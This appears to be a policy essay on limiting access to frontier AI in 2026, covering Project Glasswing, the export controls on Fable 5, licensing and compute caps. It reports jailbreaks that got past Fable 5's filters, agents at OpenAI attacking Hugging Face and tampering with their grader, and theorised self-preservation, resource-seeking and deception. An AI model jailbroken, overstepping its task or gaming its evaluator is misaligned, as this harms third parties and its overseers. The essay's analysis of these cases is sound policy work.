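An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University similarly compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are widely known. The essay predicts that any attempt to stop the spread of AI will steadily weaken.

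Toner argues that limited, targeted restrictions can lengthen the adaptation period, but does not conclude that developers should release everything at once. Better forecasts can also lengthen it, because people can start preparing before a dangerous ability appears. Toner's examples of preparation include training the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive software with the best models, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. An earlier academic paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), urged more attention to adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do, and called a society's capacity to adapt "resilience".

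How much a restriction reduces harm depends on whether defenders use the delay to make repairs. Suppose that a new ability to exploit software would cause $10 million of harm a month if everyone had it, and $2.5 million a month once defenders had finished a year of repairs. If the developer releases the model to everyone immediately and repairs start that day, the harm over the first 18 months is $135 million. If the developer restricts the model for six months and repairs start at once, the harm is $75 million, which is $60 million less. If defenders instead wait until everyone has the model to start repairs, the harm is $120 million, and the restriction saves only $15 million.

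Toner admits that the adaptation period may be too short, or the preparations too difficult. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous. The lags that AISI measured make the worry about time more pressing. Five to seven months is enough for a browser maker to fix its software's most serious flaws and send the repairs to users, but it is not long for a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update. In an assessment that AISI cites, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

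The opposite worry is that the danger was never great enough to justify the restriction. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, cyberattacks would have increased but the world would have been more or less fine. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered comparable, had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

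After a series of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called Black October, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the software industry works. He still sees an important difference between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one part of a successful attack. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find an exploitable flaw in the Firefox browser, but an attacker would still have needed to get people to visit a malicious website.

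Lambert is right that finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean more harm, particularly when defenders find them. But the lack of visible harm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. AISI identified a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the first open model to match Mythos 5, so GLM-5.3 may have been less capable than Lambert assumed. Defenders had also been using Mythos Preview to repair software for months before GLM-5.3 came out. As with GPT-2, the lack of visible harm could mean either that the delay worked or that the danger was exaggerated.

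### What the lag can predict for biology

AISI says that its results cover only cyber abilities and shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about others. Still, there is some reason to expect a similar lag in general-purpose models' knowledge of biology. METR notes that models' scores in different fields tend to rise together, so an open model that catches up in one field has probably made progress in the others. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several tests into an index of biological ability, which has kept rising over successive generations of models.

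The lag is harder to measure in biology, however. Some newer closed models score lower than their predecessors on SecureBio's index because their developers added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. An open model may then appear to have caught up with a closed one that is much more capable without its safeguards. Testers can avoid this error only if the developer gives them a version without the safeguards, as American companies did for the comparison with Kimi K3.

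The lag also doesn't show when an ability becomes dangerous. In computer security, a model that completes a cyber range has done something close to a real attack. In biology, someone still has to get materials and equipment and do the physical work, so SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually, with no clear threshold. Active Site's trial shows that test scores can be a poor guide to practical success. An open model could match the best closed one on every written test and still not help a novice much in a laboratory.

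For narrow biological tools there may be no lag, because their developers often publish the weights as soon as the tool is ready. Restricting general-purpose models would not delay these tools.

The physical work gives society more chances to intervene, such as when someone orders DNA, but some defences take much longer to prepare than a software fix. Even a modest step like the new American policy on DNA screening takes full effect only eleven months after the White House issued it. That is longer than any lag AISI has reported for open-weight models in computer security since the start of 2025. If the lag in biology is similar, officials who start writing rules only after a dangerous model appears will probably finish after an open-weight equivalent is available.

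## What happened when access to AI models was limited in 2026

A delay of a few months before open-weight models catch up is useful only if someone uses the time to fix software. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose groups of defenders to use their most capable models for computer security, and from June the American government influenced who got access.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

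OpenAI announced its programme on 5 February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for computer security at the time. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. The company acknowledged that restrictions had often got in the way of honest work. It continued to monitor everyone for suspicious activity, but people who verified their identity would face fewer obstacles. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still forbade all these users to steal data, spread malicious software or test systems without authorisation.

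In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes several new tiers. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can examine a finished program without its source code. OpenAI offered it at first only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and warned that they might have to let OpenAI keep their data to use it. The company was especially cautious about customers who reach its models through another firm's platform, because it knows less about who they are and what they are doing.

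OpenAI wanted to admit people on clear criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of the decisions over time. It thought no central authority should decide who may defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them. An identity check is cheap, and a self-employed researcher can pass it as easily as a bank's security team. However, it doesn't establish what people intend, so it works mainly as Mill's register of poisons would have, by deterring some people and helping investigators find others.

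It is hard to tell what the vetted users achieved. OpenAI said Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws, but the tool is separate from the access programme.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven organisations joined the project at its launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

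Anthropic chose members of Project Glasswing mainly by how many people depend on their software. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet the company's security requirements. These criteria resemble those of the differential access strategy, which favours defenders who can protect the tool and whom many others rely on.

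Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. A bank in the programme also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

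Mozilla's repairs are good evidence for giving Mozilla the model, but much weaker evidence for keeping it from other people, because Mozilla could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. The restriction may have helped by giving Mozilla time, since attackers without the model were less likely to find those flaws before the repaired browser reached users.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

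Outsiders can measure only part of Glasswing's work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without announcing it. But Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and publishes what happens to the flaws it reports.

Most of the delay comes after the model has found a possible flaw. Anthropic sends some candidate flaws to outside security firms, which try to reproduce them, and others directly to the software's maintainers. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidates, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and as far as it knew they had patched 629 of the flaws.

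VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, was scathing about this record. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck also complained in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes.

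| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Anthropic's dashboard shows 208 new patches over the same two months, so VulnCheck's figure of 15 probably understates the progress. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already noticed in September that the ledger and the dashboard disagreed, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully, so the mismatch isn't VulnCheck's fault. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws they had learned about from Anthropic.

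The number of candidates also overstates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the company overstated the danger. But Glasswing was meant to find flaws before attackers did, so a low number would also be expected if the project were working.

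The security expert Schneier makes a different complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, which is that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some of them, because a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing one. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint, so the company cannot change an old finding without being noticed. The fingerprints don't help anyone judge the findings that are still secret.

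Maintainers' time was the main limit on repairs. Many are volunteers, and in May some were asking Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Companies, by contrast, used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code over three weeks in the spring. They had paid staff and did not need to coordinate with strangers. For much open-source software, more people to write and check repairs would probably have helped more than wider access to Mythos.

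In early November, roughly 30,000 candidate flaws had still not reached a maintainer, though many will turn out to be minor or false alarms. Defenders of open-source software had not made full use of the seven months since Glasswing began. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, so anybody with enough computing power can now search the same software with a model about as capable as Mythos 5.

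### Excluded users and refused requests

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 organisations in June, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The programme reached no more than about one in a thousand of them. Starting with the most important software was sensible, because fixing a flaw at Apple protects more people than fixing one at a small water company. But the small company still has to install fixes and defend its own network, and attackers may prefer a target that nobody has helped.

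Access has since become easier. In October Anthropic opened its three-level Cyber Verification Program to applications and moved Glasswing's members into the most permissive level. It also cut the price. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner had used up its free credits. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the newest version, which only vetted organisations can use.

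Everyone else gets the same underlying model with filters. Anthropic first did this on 9 June, when it released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, the filtered version, to the public. If a filter detects a risky request, for example about computer security, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, describing the initial settings as "deliberately more conservative". Penn expected the filters to catch some legitimate scientific and security work.

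The filters were strictest in biology, where they initially blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that making the filter more precise before release would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which then passed about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. Users could now ask about their symptoms or lab results. The filter still caught requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

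The strict filter caught a very large share of legitimate biology requests. Passing a request to a weaker model reduces the harm to legitimate users, because a student asking how vaccines work will get a good answer from either model. A scientist designing a new drug loses much more. The 85% reduction measures only how much less often the filter acted, not whether the original settings prevented any misuse that the new ones would allow.

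Companies have begun to deal with this loss by vetting biologists too. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers more permissive filters. OpenAI has a life sciences access programme for its model GPT-Rosalind.

People might get around vetting by borrowing an approved user's account or buying access from an illegal reseller, and around filters by using a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable and Mythos users for 30 days by default so that it can look for both kinds of abuse. By June, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually.

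### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an order on advanced AI, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It promised not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation, but also said that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. It told officials to set up a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' ability to attack computers to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. Officials and the developer would choose those partners together.

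The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A programme like Glasswing would reach these defenders last. Under another clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise the government to require a licence to develop or release one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this treatment of AI with export controls on dual-use goods such as lasers. It points out that the framework would leave gaps if important developers declined to take part, or if officials needed more than 30 days to find a problem. Government systems holding sensitive details of many models could also attract attackers.

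### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government placed both models under export controls. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

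The order restricted access by nationality, but the supplier could not tell which users it covered, so all of them lost access. Nationality would also have been a poor guide to users' intentions. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Japan lost it. Export law uses nationality because it has traditionally focused on foreign states, and it is easier to write a rule that covers a state's engineers than one that covers people with bad motives.

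The administration cited national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned officials about this. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit it.

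Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, what Amazon had found added almost no risk.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said that Anthropic was not paying her, agreed. She told *The Atlantic* that the report simply showed "the model working as intended" for defence (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the government withdraws a model because it can find flaws, defenders lose a tool they use every day, while attackers can use other models that do the same thing.

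Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It believed that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, because no company knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

The best case for the government is that it could not know on 12 June how far the technique would go. A person who finds one way past a filter may soon find another, and officials can undo a suspension more easily than a successful attack on a power grid. This could justify switching a model off for a few days while experts investigate, but not sending Anthropic a letter without specific details of the concern, since the company needed those details to fix the problem.

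The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after more than two weeks offline. Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts ordinary users' harmless programming work more often, even though Anthropic itself considered what it was built to block routine defensive work.

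The dispute led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could discover it. The first score measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak that achieves only what Claude Haiku 4.5 can do for anyone would score low on it. If officials had agreed to such a scale beforehand, they might have had less reason to withdraw the model, or been able to explain more clearly why they did.

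### Officials and the choice of users

Access to Mythos 5 had begun to return four days before the controls ended. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Semafor reported that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5.

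For a few days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the version with more. If officials doubted that Anthropic's filters worked, they had a reason to check the users instead. But outsiders could not assess those checks. The Commerce Department did not say how it had chosen the organisations, according to a report cited by GovConWire, a news site for government contractors. The State of AI adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

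Location also continued to affect access after the controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations and was still working with the US government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad. A foreign electricity company that Anthropic had judged important enough to admit could therefore have to wait for a US government decision.

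OpenAI complied with a similar government request on the same day that Mythos 5 began to return. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

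OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 without an export order, and the delay was only 12 days, within the 30 suggested in the executive order. It is hard to know how free that choice was, since the government had switched off a competitor's best models two weeks earlier.

### Licensing without a law

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Officials now decide in practice when companies may release their most powerful models and who gets them first, although the June order says it authorises no compulsory licence. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found it still unpublished in mid-October, which left it unclear which models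 the framework covered. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner suggests that the government could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other, or that an official could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner does not allege that either has happened. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department. The department had named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

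The critics accept that the government should have some power to restrict AI models, but they want it governed by law. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to define the power, require disclosure and provide a right to challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

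The judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case raised very similar objections to export licensing in 1999. Their ruling no longer has legal force, but its reasoning is still a good guide to a fairer system. A published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would have required officials to tell Anthropic what was wrong and given excluded organisations somewhere to complain, while still allowing a quick suspension in June.

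Defenders of the administration can argue that a law might take years while models improve within months, and that both companies had their models back in under three weeks. This is a fair argument for temporary powers, but it doesn't justify keeping the framework secret once it is finished, because officials could publish their general criteria without revealing the classified tests.

### Attacks while the limits were in force

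This evidence doesn't show whether the restrictions made anyone safer, because nobody observed the same months without them. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September might mean that the limits failed, or it might have been much worse if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The attackers' use of cheap open models and resold access is consistent with either explanation, since they may have chosen those tools because they could not get better ones or because the tools were good enough.

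The export controls were a poor natural experiment, although they began and ended suddenly, as the closure of the ephedrine suppliers did in 1995. The drug suppliers had been trading for long enough that normal prices and hospital admissions were known. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so there was no normal level of misuse to compare with the weeks when it was off. Attackers could also keep using other models throughout. A rise or fall in attacks that June would therefore have proved very little about the effect of the controls.

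Some smaller questions would be easier to answer, such as how much access helps defenders. Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations in April and 150 in June, so a researcher who had their records could compare how quickly the two groups repaired serious flaws in May, when only the first group had the model. The comparison would be unfair because the first group included some of the world's richest software companies. A company that can't admit every suitable applicant at once could choose the next group by lottery. Comparing winners with losers would then give a much better estimate of the benefit.

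Such a lottery still could not measure how many attacks a restriction prevents. Attackers don't apply for access or report their failures, and the attack that matters most may almost never happen. But companies know how many applicants they reject, how many accounts they close for misuse and how often honest users successfully challenge a refusal. Publishing these figures would at least show how precisely the restrictions target the people they are meant for.

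### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such voluntary steps as part of a broader argument for slower development. The public can still use existing models such as Fable 5.2.

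The pause puts Anthropic roughly back where it was in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards. In June it decided its new filters were good enough to release Fable 5, even though they blocked a good deal of harmless work. A more capable model would need filters that miss even less, and making the existing ones stricter would block more legitimate requests. Waiting for more precise filters avoids this, but in the meantime people with no interest in security or biology go without the model's other benefits.

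Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters have improved enough. It loses sales each month it waits, so it has a commercial reason to set a low standard. An outside test would make its eventual decision easier to trust. The pause also applies only to Anthropic. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, people who want to misuse AI can use that model, while Anthropic's customers either go without the new model or switch to the competitor's.

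## The case for limiting general-purpose AI, and how it differs from restricting a tool

Companies and officials designed most of the access limits of 2026 to keep AI models away from people who might misuse them. In July 2026, however, AI agents caused harm without anyone misusing them. Agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps and can use other software and the internet. A swarm of agents running inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work, he writes. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Checking users would not have prevented this, because OpenAI itself was running the agents.

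People who want to limit general-purpose AI regardless of who uses it often have this kind of failure in mind. Their case depends on how general-purpose models differ from narrow tools.

### Five differences from a narrow tool

| | Narrow tool, such as a protein-design program | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| How many uses are harmless? | Most, but all within one field | Nearly all, across every field |
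| Can anyone separate the dangerous ability? | Rarely, because the useful ability is the same one | Partly for virology, hardly at all for finding software flaws |
| Can it refuse a request? | No | Yes, though some users get round the refusals |
| Can it act on its own? | Usually not | Yes, when someone sets it up as an agent |
| Can its developer recall it? | Rarely, because the weights are often public | Yes, but only while the weights stay private |

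A limit on a whole general-purpose model affects nearly everyone, so it has to prevent far more harm than a limit on a narrow tool to be worthwhile.

Precise limits are often easier to put on a general-purpose model than on a specialized tool. The drug discovery program MegaSyn designed toxins with the same ability it used to design medicines, so nobody could remove its ability to design toxins and keep its ability to design medicines. A developer can put at least some of a language model's virology knowledge in a separate module and switch it off. A language model can also decline a request, whereas MegaSyn processes whatever it receives. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for all its users in June, which nobody can do with a program that laboratories around the world have downloaded.

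Those differences call for careful rules on access to general-purpose models, but probably not for limits on the models themselves. The main reason to limit the models too is that they can act without waiting for a person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) contrasts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with agents that do research. People give AlphaFold a problem, choose its training data and decide what counts as success. An agent can break a goal into smaller tasks, look up information, write and run programs, detect its mistakes and change its plan.

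An AI system can act autonomously without being general-purpose. King's robot scientist, Adam, chose experiments on yeast genes, ran them with laboratory equipment and revised its hypotheses based on the results. But Adam worked only on yeast, which limited the ways it could go wrong.

### Agency and neutrality

Pitt's defence of neutrality relies on a gun having no preferences. If a gun kills someone, we explain the death by what a person wanted or carelessly allowed. This is less true of an AI agent. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce the number of unresolved customer complaints, and it closes them all without answering any. The manager did not want that or ask for it. The explanation has to include what the agent was aiming at as well as what the manager wanted.

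*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. The complaints are a case of goal misspecification, where the stated goal leaves out something people care about. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that produces good behaviour during training but not later. For example, an agent might learn to satisfy its testers instead of its customers, and nobody would notice until the testers had gone. In reward tampering, an agent takes control of whatever scores its work. The July agents' attempt on their grader looks like an example.

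Bengio and colleagues also expect agents to develop dangerous intermediate goals, whatever their main goal is. An agent whose goal is to resolve complaints can't do so if someone switches it off, and it can resolve more of them with more computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire computers, even though no one gave it either goal.

Danaher thought the neutrality thesis would lose much of its appeal if machines became agents with preferences of their own. Pitt could answer that a model is a file of numbers that can't endorse anything, and that any values it reflects are those of the people who trained it. Pitt's worry about people blaming machines for their own choices also applies here, since OpenAI was responsible for its agents. However, an AI model can be judged separately from its users, by how often it does harm that none of them asked for, and this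 conflicts with the thesis that only uses and users can be judged.

Many failures of such models so far are well described as defects, like bad brakes on a car, which nobody considers a threat to the neutrality of cars. But repairing a car's brakes fixes the problem, while an agent that meets an obstacle may try to get around it. Its developer therefore has to take precautions that no carmaker needs, even if the agent has no values in Pitt's sense.

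Vetting users does not reduce the risk that a model does serious harm while its developer is testing it. Suppose that this risk is 1%, and that each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the model. Vetting that cuts the number of users to a thousand reduces the chance of at least one misuse from 63% to 0.1%, but the total risk is still about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the model itself. Cutting the number to a hundred would still leave slightly more than 1%. Vetting does help if a model fails only after release, because fewer people are then running it, but the developer always has access.

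### Systems that lack one of the ingredients

Some proposals would keep powerful AI but limit the properties that make it hard to control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks society can manage a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow; a highly capable model that only answers questions, which is general but passive; and a simple personal assistant, which may be general and autonomous but isn't very capable. A system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three properties could replace people entirely, and Aguirre considers anything far beyond that level uncontrollable. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties or has it only to a degree that people can control.

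Bengio and colleagues propose a system without autonomy, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Its training rewards accurate explanations and probabilities, not success in changing the world. It could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also check the actions that AI agents propose and block any it estimates are too likely to cause harm.

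In a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", Eric Drexler instead proposed limiting the scope of each system. He argued that many specialised services, each with a bounded task, could together do what people want from a general superintelligent agent. One service might translate a contract and another check it for errors, without either having long-term goals.

Developers of all these designs face commercial pressure to add back what was left out. If a system only answers questions, a customer can ask it for the best next step, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. A short program can do the same without the customer. Since 2019 the leading companies have mostly built general-purpose models and turned them into agents, because customers will pay for work they don't have to supervise. One developer setting a good example is therefore unlikely to be enough, and Aguirre wants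 the law to reinforce it.

Scientist AI would still be a dual-use tool. It could explain a toxin to a poisoner as well as to a doctor, so it would need vetted access or something similar. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan and argue that the design would become safer with more computing power. That claim is important because they cite experiments in which current models became more prone to deception with more computing power.

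### Caps on computing power

A law against dangerous AI needs something inspectors can measure. Aguirre proposes a hard limit on the computing power used to train a model and another on how fast it can run. Computing power is easy to count, and the most capable models need a huge amount of it. The supply of computing power also has a physical bottleneck, as the supply of synthetic DNA does. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

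The chips could help enforce the limits. They could be designed to connect only to chips in an approved group, which would prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster. They could also stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence. A regulator could check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time is at most 150 kilometres away.

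*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors limits on computing power over limits based on safety tests, because a test can't detect a danger nobody has thought of. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general-purpose models, then after five years a developer could stay under a fixed cap and build a model that would have taken about 98 times the cap at the start.

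Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the cap whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing power than before. This would keep the cap relevant, but regulators might eventually have to police ordinary people's computers, a problem that both Toner and Doctorow foresaw. A cap is therefore much better for delaying something by several years than for preventing it permanently.

Aguirre would add strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, meaning that the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. More limited systems would have a "safe harbour" of ordinary liability, which applies only to carelessness. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei favours keeping ordinary liability for all AI companies. Under Amodei's rule, a company that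 took reasonable care would owe nothing if its model still shut down a power grid. Aguirre's rule gives the company a reason not to build such a model until it is confident it can control it. But no form of liability works well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company, because the company couldn't pay for most of the harm.

### A ban, by law or by court order

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports developing it. In the institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

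The poll is good evidence that few Americans want the companies to go as fast as they can. It is weaker evidence of support for a ban, since it is easy to say that something should be safe first. People might answer differently if the question mentioned delays to new medicines or a Chinese lead in AI. Aguirre helped found the institute, so the statement is not independent support for his essay.

Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that four non-profits asked a judge in November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The groups argue that the companies are breaking a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say that responding to the danger has taken resources from their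 other work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include using AI to improve itself and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the July attack and that OpenAI didn't discover it for days. It lists other incidents in which agents allegedly acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

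This differs from the lawsuits against Sony and Grokster, which concerned what customers did with a product. If agents broke into computers when no customer wanted them to, the companies can't blame the customers. The incidents are good evidence that current controls sometimes fail, but a judge could order better controls instead of a halt.

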